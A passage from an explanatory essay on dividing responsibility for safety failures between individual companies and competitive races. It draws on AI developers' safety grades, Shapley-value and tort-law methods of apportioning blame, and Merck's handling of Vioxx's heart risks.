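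Vanneste also simulated businesses whose profits depended equally on their industry and on the individual business. With two businesses in each industry, the method that adds up squares attributed 51% of the spread in profits to industry and 19% to the business. With 167 businesses in each industry, the figures were 33% and 38%, even though the strengths of the two effects had not changed. The 90% in the heart-valve example comes from the same method with two companies per industry, so it probably overstates the industry's share.

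These studies show that companies in the same market can differ a lot for years, which is a reason to doubt that a market dictates what its members do. But as Bowman and Helfat point out, variance measures differences, not levels. If every company in every industry cut a month of testing, the variance in testing time would not change, and this kind of analysis would not detect the cut.

### What the same method would need for safety

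To repeat the exercise for safety, researchers would first need a number that means roughly the same thing in every industry, as return on assets does for profit. One candidate is the share of planned tests that a company finishes before launch, although a company could raise it by planning fewer tests. Serious accident counts are harder to manipulate, but such accidents are so rare that luck could make a careless company look safer than a careful one for years. Researchers would need many years of data to separate the effect of a company's habits from luck.

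Researchers would also need to compare several industries, some with a fierce race and some without. Even then, the share they attributed to industry would include everything that companies in an industry have in common, such as the difficulty of the science and the strictness of the law. To isolate the effect of competition, they need markets that are alike in most other ways. The garages in Bennett and colleagues' emissions study were in such markets, but none exist for advanced AI, where a few developers compete in more or less a single race.

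### How much do AI developers differ?

The best recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded them in six areas, from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The grades below cover four of those areas. A *safety framework* is a company's document setting out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Existential safety* means preparing for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

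| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
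| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The overall scores vary widely, with Anthropic further from Mistral (2.33 points) than from a straight A (1.34 points). On its face, this favours explaining the grades by differences between firms. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies chasing the same technology, but Anthropic got a B for governance and xAI got an F, so the race doesn't seem to have forced xAI's grade.

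The differences in grades also don't follow national law in any simple way. The three companies with failing overall grades are from the United States, China and Europe, and Mistral, the European one, came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the companies may not be under the same pressure. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know they are behind skimp more on safety, so a single race could produce a wide safety gap between leaders and followers even if the companies did not differ in character. DeepSeek, for example, had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose its companies.

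The grades also partly measure openness. The experts relied mainly on public documents, and the Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also sent every company a survey. The five that answered are the top five in the table, and answering was one of the 37 indicators. Some of the bottom four may do safety work that the graders never saw, though a company that won't describe its safety work has little reason to object to being graded without it.

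On some measures the companies barely differ. The three leaders all got a C+ for risk assessment. None of the nine ran *human uplift trials* (controlled experiments on how much an AI system helps people do serious harm) on the models the Institute examined. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The best grade for existential safety was a D+.

The low ceiling on all the companies' grades fits a structural account, because if thorough preparation makes a company fall out of the race, no company still in the race will have done it. It fits a firm-level account equally well. Each of the nine boards may have decided separately that the work wasn't worth the money, and the grades would look the same as if they had all faced one constraint. The grades don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI had run out of affordable improvements when they reached D+. It is also possible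 that nobody yet knows how to do the work well, in which case a company with no rivals and a very cautious chief executive might get a D+ too.

Two of the graders emphasized different things in the same results, and both could be right. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous".

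Testing time would be the closest measure of a rushed release, but none of the 37 indicators covers it. The graders learned that outside testers of OpenAI's models finished only after the company's staff were already using the models widely. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so there is nothing to compare this with.

### Does caution fall when a rival moves?

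Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its culture and habits stay roughly the same. If Alder had always tested for three months and cut to two only after Birch announced a date, then Birch's announcement mattered. If Alder had already been testing for only two months in the years before it had any rivals, competition is a poor explanation for the short testing.

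The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to a danger line. Some of the new versions are *rival-contingent commitments*, safety promises whose content depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

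A clause about competitors is strong evidence that the race influenced the people who wrote it. But the clause is the company's own account of its reasons, and the company usually decides whether a rival's conduct has met the condition. Similar retreats by four companies could also have a common cause other than the race. For instance, the same four companies dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Fear of losing ground to rivals would produce that pattern, but so would stronger government demand.

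Other companies changed places. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the December 2025 edition of the Index. By July 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Both were in the same race throughout, so the race alone can't explain why one rose and the other fell. But part of xAI's fall may come from changes in measurement. xAI didn't return the survey this time, and the Institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use to an area in which xAI got an F.

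In a stricter version of the test, researchers would list every change to each company's testing time or release policy, then check whether the changes cluster after rivals' launches more than chance would explain. Even a clear result would show only that a particular company gives way under pressure, and another company might have held out.

### Would an ordinarily careful company have done the same?

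In the *replacement test*, investigators consider whether a different, ordinarily careful company would have made the same decision in the same position. The test bears most directly on Alder's case. It's also the hardest of the five to run because the careful company is hypothetical, so investigators need something real to use in its place.

One option is to compare the company with a peer that has a similar lead, cash and customers, which is a better comparison than the best company in the industry. If the peer kept both its third month of testing and its customers, then Alder had *room for choice*, meaning it could have acted more safely without losing its place in the market. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, and it remains one of the leading developers. That shows some room for choice, but losing one contract is a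 much smaller threat than a rival who might take the whole market.

Another stand-in is a new chief executive at the same company. Bowman and Helfat summarise four studies that estimated how much of the variation in companies' profitability was associated with changes of chief executive. In three of them the share was between 6% and 15%, but those researchers first attributed as much as they could to the company and its circumstances, and only the remainder to the chief executive. In the fourth, which described companies by measurable features such as size and debt, the share was 44%. So even for profit, where the data are good, there's no agreed estimate of how much the chief executive matters.

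Boards don't choose new chief executives at random, either. If Alder's board wants speed, it will probably replace one hasty chief executive with another. The second will cut the third month too, and the cut will look like the result of market pressure even though the board's preference for speed caused it.

Comparing a company with an "ordinarily careful" one can also mislead. Two other developers had shortened their tests the year before Alder did, so Alder was behaving normally by its industry's standards. If every company lowers its standards together, comparing them with each other will not reveal the failing. It is safer to take the standard from outside the race, such as from the company's own policy before the race began or from the practice of another industry with similar dangers.

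### What did people write down at the time?

Emails, minutes and risk assessments can show what managers knew and which options they thought they had. Investigators should look in particular for warnings from staff, an estimate of what a safer option would cost, and the first mention of competition.

A warning shows that the company knew about the danger, but not that it could have waited without losing business. Alder's head of testing may have been right about the drug interactions, and the chief executive may also have been right that a month's delay would lose the contracts.

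The cost estimate is more informative. If Alder's managers had compared the likely loss of contracts with the likely cost of an accident, they would have been doing something like the calculation in the two-company game, and outsiders could check their figures. If nobody at Alder ever estimated what a month's delay would cost, nobody there knew whether the company had to hurry, and a later claim that it had no choice would be a guess.

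The competitive argument is better evidence when it was recorded as the decision was made. If the minutes of the meeting where the company cut the tests include "Birch is about to launch", that is reasonable evidence that its rival Birch influenced the decision. The same sentence in a press release after the injury is much weaker evidence, because the company then has a motive to share the blame. Public statements before a launch aren't much better. The Institute's graders found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct.

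Competition can be missing from a company's minutes because everyone took it for granted, or appear there as a slogan that managers use to win any argument. Warnings may be missing because staff were afraid to write them down. According to the Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and its graders criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company.

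The worst problem is that outsiders see only some companies' records, mostly through lawsuits, leaks or official investigations, which usually follow a disaster. Investigators may read many emails from a company that launched early and none from one that waited. If both companies received the same warnings and worried equally about rivals, investigators can't tell from those emails why only one launched early.

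### What happens when the pressure changes from outside?

An outside shock is an event that changes the pressure on companies but that they did not cause. It can be informative because its timing has nothing to do with any one company's character. If companies with quite different managers all change course when the pressure changes, the pressure probably matters more than the managers.

Companies' responses to new laws are often a poor test of whether a failing is a company's own or comes from pressure on everyone. As American and European compliance deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks or updated old ones. The Institute's graders still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Structural and firm-level accounts both predict that companies will move together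 when the rules change, since even a reckless company will publish a document if the law demands one.

A better shock would change the pressure without including a call for caution. Suppose a court in an unrelated patent case bars Birch from selling its assistant for six months, just before Alder's launch. If Alder restores its third month of testing, then the race had squeezed it out. If Alder launches on the original date with the same tests missing, it's hard to blame competition from Birch.

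Real events rarely isolate the effect of competition. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Researchers could check whether other developers tested their own models for longer while a strong competitor was absent. But the order also gave those developers reason to fear they might be next, so a slower launch might come from fear of the government rather than from reduced competition. Companies also see most rules coming and start to adjust early, which makes the change a rule causes look smaller than it was.

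### Companies that chose the race, and companies that set its pace

All five tests compare companies already in the market, which are not a random sample. Vanneste warns that variance studies find "correlates, not causes", and gives the example of a corporation that is good at picking profitable industries. Its success appears in the figures as an effect of the industry, although it results from the corporation's choices.

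Much the same could happen with safety. If people who enjoy speed and risk start AI companies, while cautious people with the same skills go into medical devices, AI companies would behave alike because of who founded them. A researcher running the spread test might wrongly attribute their haste to competitive pressure. A company that says the race left it no choice may be right about its launch date and still have to explain why it entered the race.

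Competition also affects which companies survive. In the earlier example, the careful Birch lost the contracts to the hasty Alder four times out of five. Suppose ten separate markets each begin with one hasty company and one careful one, at the same odds, and the loser closes. On average, eight of the ten survivors will be hasty. Someone who later counts only the survivors will conclude that nearly every company in the business cuts corners, although half of the original companies didn't.

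That is a structural effect, because competition removed the careful companies, but it doesn't show that competition made any of the survivors hasty. The sample probably has some of this bias, since the Institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their models. A developer that slowed down for safety and fell behind would be unlikely to be included.

Large companies raise a different problem because they help create the pressure they cite. Suppose Alder shortens its tests after Birch launches, and Birch then shortens its own after Alder launches. By the change-over-time test, the market would be to blame both times, even though the market consists of Alder and Birch. One of the Institute's graders judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, Anthropic's decision became part of the conditions its rivals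 faced. A company does something similar when it lobbies against mandatory testing and later points out that no law required the tests.

Investigators can ask how much of the pressure would remain if the company had stayed out or held back. If Mistral had never existed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably be racing just as hard, so Mistral can fairly treat the race as outside pressure. The leading companies can't claim this as easily. In their case, investigators need to trace the sequence of launches and broken promises to find out who moved first, and whether the others had any reason to follow besides that first move.

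## Can responsibility be divided into percentages?

Even investigators who made all five comparisons and agreed on every fact might disagree about how much of a harm to attribute to the company and how much to the race. Suppose they had somehow measured the yearly chance that a medical assistant seriously harms a patient, for each kind of company in each kind of market:

| | Calm market | Race |
|---|---|---|
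| Careful company | 1% | 3% |
| Careless company | 4% | 12% |

Alder, the careless company in a race, has a risk of 12%. A careful company in a calm market has a risk of 1%, which leaves 11 percentage points to explain. If a careful company took Alder's place, the risk would fall from 12% to 3%, so carelessness seems to account for 9 of the 11 points. If the race ended and Alder stayed careless, the risk would fall from 12% to 4%, so the race seems to account for 8. Together these shares add up to 17 points, which is more than the 11 to be divided.

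Suppose that 12 of every 100 companies like Alder harm a patient in a given year. On the simplest reading of the table, one of the 12 would have done so without either cause, three through carelessness even in a calm market, and two because of the race even if they had been careful. The other six harmed a patient only because carelessness and the race were both present. Removing either cause would prevent all six, so they are counted under both causes, which accounts for the extra six.

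Researchers who study disease often find that the shares they attribute to different causes add up to more than 100%. Global estimates attribute 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. As *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out, these add up to 115.8%. The total can correctly exceed 100% because some people who smoked and drank would have avoided the cancer if they had given up either habit, so their deaths count under both. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes this overlap as an advantage, since it gives health services more than one way to prevent the same case.

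Ending the race would remove two-thirds of Alder's risk (8 points of 12), and replacing Alder with a careful company would remove three-quarters of the same risk. Because these reductions overlap, Alder cannot use the first figure to argue that it is responsible for at most a third.

### Averaging over the orders

The usual way to make the shares add up is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method starts with neither cause present, adds the causes one at a time, and records how much each raises the risk. Each cause's share is its average increase across every possible order.

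| Order | Points from carelessness | Points from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, then the race | 3 (from 1% to 4%) | 8 (from 4% to 12%) |
| The race, then carelessness | 9 (from 3% to 12%) | 2 (from 1% to 3%) |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The company gets 6 of the 11 points (55%), and the race gets 5 (45%). With two causes, each gets the points it would have added alone plus half of the six-point overlap.

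There is a respectable argument for using the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide a group's blame among its members, and it is the only method that meets their three conditions. The method must assign all of the blame, ignore the members' names, and never give a member less blame in one situation than in another if the member contributes more to every possible group in the first. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) makes a similar argument for using it to divide the compensation owed by companies that fixed prices together.

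The equal split of the six overlapping points depends mostly on the conditions, since nothing in the table favours it. Ignoring names seems fair among fishermen or members of a cartel, but a company and a race are very different things. Someone who thinks that only people and organisations can be at fault may want Alder to answer for all six points, which gives the company 9 and the race 2. Someone who thinks that Alder had almost no choice may give all six to the race, which leaves the company with 3.

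The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, leaves room for this kind of judgment. It proposes dividing damages by causation as far as possible, then dividing the rest by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that this matches a weighted version of the Shapley value, in which the parties need not share the overlap equally. For Alder, causation assigns 3 points to the company and 2 to the race. Dividing the other 6 requires a judgment about fault, which measuring risk cannot settle.

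It may also be wrong to insist on dividing up all the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say what percentage of it is due to any one ingredient.

### Points, ratios and starting lines

Carelessness multiplies the risk by four in either market, and the race multiplies it by three for either company. Together they multiply it by 12, so the two causes don't interact when we compare risks as ratios. The race does make carelessness worse when we measure risk in points, because carelessness adds 3 points in a calm market and 9 in a race. Points are better for counting injured patients, while ratios may be more useful for predicting what would happen in a market with a different starting risk.

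Logarithms make it possible to divide responsibility on the ratio scale, because they turn multiplication into addition. Carelessness then gets log 4 / log 12, or 56%, almost the same as before. But the two scales don't always agree so closely. If carelessness doubled the risk and the race multiplied it by 50, together taking it from 0.1% to 10%, the company's share would be 26% on the percentage-point scale and 15% on the ratio scale.

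The definitions of "careful" and "calm" matter more. Alder's lawyers could count a typical company in its industry as careful, though it might be twice as risky as a really careful one. Its critics could define a calm market as one with mild competition, which might double the risk compared with no competition. Alder's risk is 12% in every row below.

| Comparison | Company's share | Race's share |
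|---|---|---|
| Really careful company, no competition | 55% | 45% |
| Typical company, no competition | 40% | 60% |
| Really careful company, mild competition | 75% | 25% |

So the larger share of responsibility can fall on either the company or the race, depending on where one chooses to start measuring. This is one more reason to take the standard of care from outside the industry.

The result also depends on how many causes we count. Suppose Alder's carelessness required both a chief executive who cut the tests and a board that failed to stop it. Three causes can be arranged in six orders, and averaging over them gives the chief executive 3.5 points, the board 3.5 and the race 4. The company's total rises from 6 points to 7, although neither the company nor the market has changed.

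### When several companies would each have caused the harm

In the cases so far, removing either cause reduced the risk. Now suppose a hospital consults both Alder's assistant and Birch's, and a nurse gives a patient a painkiller if either assistant calls it safe. Both do, and the painkiller makes the patient bleed. The nurse would still have given it if only one assistant had called it safe. Neither answer is therefore a but-for cause, and a strict but-for test would clear both companies.

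Lawyers call such harm *overdetermined*. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the standard example of two campers whose untended fires merge and burn down a lodge that either fire would have destroyed. Clearing both campers would be absurd, and the *Restatement* counts each one's negligence as a cause. Under the more general *NESS test*, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Alder's answer was enough to harm the patient without Birch's, so it counts as a cause under this test.

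The NESS test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each one contributed. In another of their examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units are lethal. One firm pours 50 units and the others 30 each. The but-for test identifies only the 50-unit firm as a cause, because the other two pour just 60 units together, although the 50-unit firm couldn't have killed the fish alone. If we add the firms one at a time, the 50-unit firm brings the total past 75 in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one. The Shapley value therefore gives it two-thirds of the responsibility and the others a sixth each. Dividing responsibility by volume would give it 45% and the others 27% each.

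Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how close a cause came to being decisive. Their *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the hospital, Alder and Birch each have a degree of 1/2. If the harm needed both Alder's carelessness and the race, each has a degree of 1.

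These degrees are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 100%. The six winning votes in the close election add up to 600%. The degrees also ignore the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses. It would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so each has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the person with the heavier load seems more responsible, and suggest weighting the contributions. They also note that their measure can clash with a principle of injury law, that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the harm. This matters in a race. If five assistants had all given the nurse the same bad answer, each company's degree would be only 1/5, and every extra careless company would lower the others' degrees further.

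Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as a person's expected degree of responsibility before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. Only that marksman is responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The expectation can be based on what someone believed or on what they ought to have known. Alder never ran the drug-interaction tests, so its degree of blame depends heavily on which of these we use.

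A race can also make each participant seem almost blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference. He is therefore almost blameless by a measure that considers one person at a time, even though the group wipes out the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern propose assessing the group's blame first, reducing it if coordinating would have been very difficult, and then dividing it among the members. If this is right, the blame for a race among AI developers depends partly on how hard it would have been for them to agree to slow down.

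### How courts divide the bill

Courts have to reach a figure even when the theory is unsettled. Suppose the patient's injury cost $100,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to Alder, 30% to a pharmacy that ignored a warning, and 10% to the patient. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules for turning such percentages into money.

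Under *comparative fault*, the court subtracts the patient's own 10%, which leaves $90,000. Under *several liability*, Alder owes $60,000 and the pharmacy $30,000, and if the pharmacy is bankrupt, the patient can't collect its share. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $90,000 from Alder, which can then try to recover $30,000 from the pharmacy. The choice between several liability and joint and several liability determines who bears the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, but doesn't change anyone's percentage of fault.

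In some states, a victim with half or more of the fault gets nothing. A patient with $100,000 in damages would receive $51,000 if the jury assigned them 49% of the fault, but nothing if it assigned them 50%. A jury probably cannot measure fault to the nearest percentage point.

None of these rules assigns a share of fault to the race, because courts divide fault among people and organisations, and a race can't be sued. Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar problem with AI systems, which also can't be sued. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases of harm involving AI, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. Participants who had blamed the AI moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company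 that deployed the system, in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. Jurors who blame the race might also shift that blame in unexpected ways when told that the race can't legally bear fault.

A civil court would normally ask whether the patient would more likely than not have escaped harm if Alder had been careful. In the table, that chance is 9 in 12, so Alder would be liable for the full damages, less any share assigned to the patient. The patient would have had an 8 in 12 chance of escaping harm without the race, but that doesn't reduce what Alder owes.

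American courts have occasionally gone further than blaming one company at a time. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case before the Supreme Court of California, Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. In an earlier case, *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man, and one of them had hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. But both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell might not have sued the company that made her mother's pills.

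The court's solution was *market-share liability*. If the injured person sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each pays a percentage of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills that caused the injury. A company that sold 20% of the DES would pay for about 20% of each injury, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm its own pills did. The judges accepted that the shares would be inexact and compared them with a jury's estimates of fault. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury.

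Market-share liability divides all the damages among the sellers and assigns none of the blame to the market. The court also considered a theory much closer to a structural account, under which an industry's shared safety standard is the cause of the injury and every company that follows it contributes. It rejected this theory for DES, partly because there were so many manufacturers and the government had helped to set the standards. It added that following those standards doesn't excuse a company for the harm its own product does.

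Market-share liability will probably apply to AI companies only rarely, because their products differ and their records usually show which system gave an answer. A 2026 Colorado law, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, divides fault for some discriminatory automated decisions between the system's developers and deployers. Like market-share liability, it divides responsibility among organisations that can be sued.

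### When a percentage is worth having

The figures of 9 and 8 points are useful even though they don't add up. A board can use the 9 to see how much a more careful company would reduce the risk in the same race, and a legislature can use the 8 to see how much ending the race alone would reduce it. Researchers could in principle estimate the 9 by comparing companies that are in the race now. The 8 is much harder to estimate because it requires the risk from a careless company in a market without a race, and advanced AI has no such market to observe.

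That missing number also makes a percentage split very uncertain. If the careless company's risk in a calm market were 2% instead of 4%, the Shapley value would give the company 5 of the 11 points. At 10%, the company would get 9. Calling an AI failure "55% the company's fault" therefore relies on a guess about the company's risk without the race, a choice of scale, and a rule for dividing the overlap.

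A jury can more easily defend assigning 60% of the fault to Alder, because somebody has to pay the patient and the figure records a decision about who pays how much. The figure becomes misleading if someone later quotes it as a measurement of how much of the harm the company caused.

For most other purposes, a range is better. In the original table, the company's share is from 3 to 9 of the 11 points, depending on who gets the overlap, and the race's is from 2 to 8. These ranges are too wide to tell which matters more, but neither share is negligible. The range can be narrower in other cases. Suppose the race raised a careful company's risk only from 1% to 1.2%, and a careless company's only from 11% to 12%. The company's share would be between 91% and 98% however we divided the overlap, and it would be fair to say that the company was responsible for nearly all of the extra risk.

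## What do drug safety failures show about companies and competition?

The painkiller Vioxx is a good case for testing both accounts. Its maker, the American company Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and the lawsuits that followed made about 20 million pages of Merck's internal documents public. A rival drug, Celebrex, worked in the same way and reached the market only months before Vioxx. The two companies competed for the same patients under the same regulator, so their conduct can be compared.

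### Two drugs, five months apart

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes. COX-2 helps to produce pain and inflammation, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps blood to clot. Blocking both relieves pain but can make the stomach bleed. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cite an estimate that such damage killed 16,500 Americans a year. A drug that blocked only COX-2 might save lives and earn billions. After a researcher announced the discovery of COX-2 in 1991, drug companies raced to find such a drug.

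Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008) reconstructs the story of the painkiller Vioxx from Merck's papers. To win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Merck submitted trials of about 5,000 patients, none of them designed to look for heart attacks. Stomach damage was the known drawback of painkillers, so this was less careless than it sounds. But there were some warnings. In 1997 Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania showed in a Merck-funded study that Vioxx interfered with a hormone that thins the blood and relaxes the blood vessels. He suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the risk, and both declined.

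The FDA approved Celebrex in December 1998 and Vioxx in May 1999. Pfizer marketed Celebrex, at first with the company that had developed it. Merck probably didn't rush Vioxx to market, since it had finished the trials that the FDA required, and at least one competitor was no more eager to study heart risks. Merck's conduct over the next five years is harder to defend.

### Twenty heart attacks against four

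In 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to Vioxx at twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems (2.1 per 100 patients a year, against 4.5). But 0.4% of them had a heart attack, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Bombardier and her co-authors described this difference as a *lower* rate in the naproxen group.

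The published trial had also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. In *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, put the full count at 20 in the Vioxx group and 4 in the comparison group. That made the risk five times as high with Vioxx, instead of 4.25 times. At least two of the trial's authors had known about the missing cases four and a half months before publication. According to CMAJ, Merck answered that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. But Prospect reports that the researchers stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data, so the cut-off favoured Vioxx.

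The Vioxx group had 21 fewer of the most serious gut complications than the naproxen group (16 against 37) but 16 more heart attacks. A doctor who saw both numbers might well have prescribed Vioxx only to patients with stomach problems and healthy hearts.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them by stopping blood from clotting, as aspirin does. Merck promoted the second explanation. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, which is more than aspirin does. *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds et al* (McMahon and Scott, 2010) notes that Merck's press release of March 2000 cited no study to support the idea. In a warning letter to Merck in September 2001, the FDA accepted that the naproxen explanation was possible but objected that Merck had presented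 it as fact and hadn't mentioned that Vioxx might cause heart attacks.

### The withdrawal and the harm

The placebo-controlled APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. After these results, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

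By then, doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* gives an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States alone. Estimates of deaths vary more. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 10,000, while a study that *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites gives between 40,000 and 60,000. Researchers get such totals by multiplying an added risk by the number of people exposed, so a small change in either number greatly alters the total.

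Such an estimate cannot identify which patients had heart attacks because of the drug, since heart attacks are common in older people anyway. That uncertainty helped Merck in court. It lost the first case, with damages of $253 million, and then won 12 of the next 17. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle with about 50,000 claimants.

Merck's 2011 guilty plea covered only its promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion Dollars* reports that Merck would plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay a fine of about $322 million. It paid another $628 million to settle civil claims, including allegations that it had misled people about the drug's effects on the heart. The evidence that it did mislead them comes from the documents rather than the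 plea.

### The case against Merck

In March 2000 Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events in the VIGOR trial "are clearly there". Publicly, the company said Vioxx didn't raise cardiovascular risk. It trained sales staff with a card game called "Dodge Ball Vioxx", whose cards were awkward questions from doctors, and told them not to bring up VIGOR if a doctor asked about heart risks. It also kept a list of doctors and their attitudes to the drug. A Stanford professor complained that Merck staff had approached critics' academic bosses and threatened to cut off research money.

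When a 73-year-old woman on Vioxx died in another trial, the Merck scientist who had to classify the death thought a heart attack was the most likely cause. Prospect reports that his superior wanted the cause listed as unknown to avoid raising concerns, and the company recorded it that way.

The most damaging evidence comes from two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen couldn't explain any difference in deaths. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, found that a Merck statistician had analysed the deaths in April 2001, counting patients in their assigned groups even after they stopped taking the drug. There were 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to the placebo. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA counts of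 29 and 17, which apparently left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped treatment.

When the FDA asked about the gap, Merck attributed it to chance. One of the trials continued for about two more years without an independent safety board, and the FDA didn't receive the fuller data until 2003. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer who was suing Merck, which is a reason for some caution, but the April 2001 figures are Merck's own. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, company spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

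### The case against the market

Vioxx earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Berman (2021). Most large drug companies needed several products of that size to keep their place in the industry, and each patent eventually ran out. Merck spent $160 million advertising Vioxx to the American public and assigned 3,000 salespeople to it. In *Author's Reply*, Kravitz (2006) suggested a two-year ban on such advertising for new drugs, so that doctors would learn more about the risks before millions of people asked for them. He said he wasn't accusing Merck of acting improperly.

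Some doctors who noticed the heart attacks in VIGOR prescribed Pfizer's Celebrex instead, so a frank warning would have sent Merck's customers to its rival. Merck's staff clearly had Pfizer in mind. In 2001 they compared the two drugs in a trial of 450 patients and found that Vioxx relieved pain no better, while eight people on it had minor cardiovascular problems, compared with two on Celebrex. A Merck scientist emailed colleagues about keeping the result "VERY TIGHT for the moment". In another internal document, Merck staff described a critic of Vioxx, a doctor, as loyal to Pfizer and recommended discrediting him.

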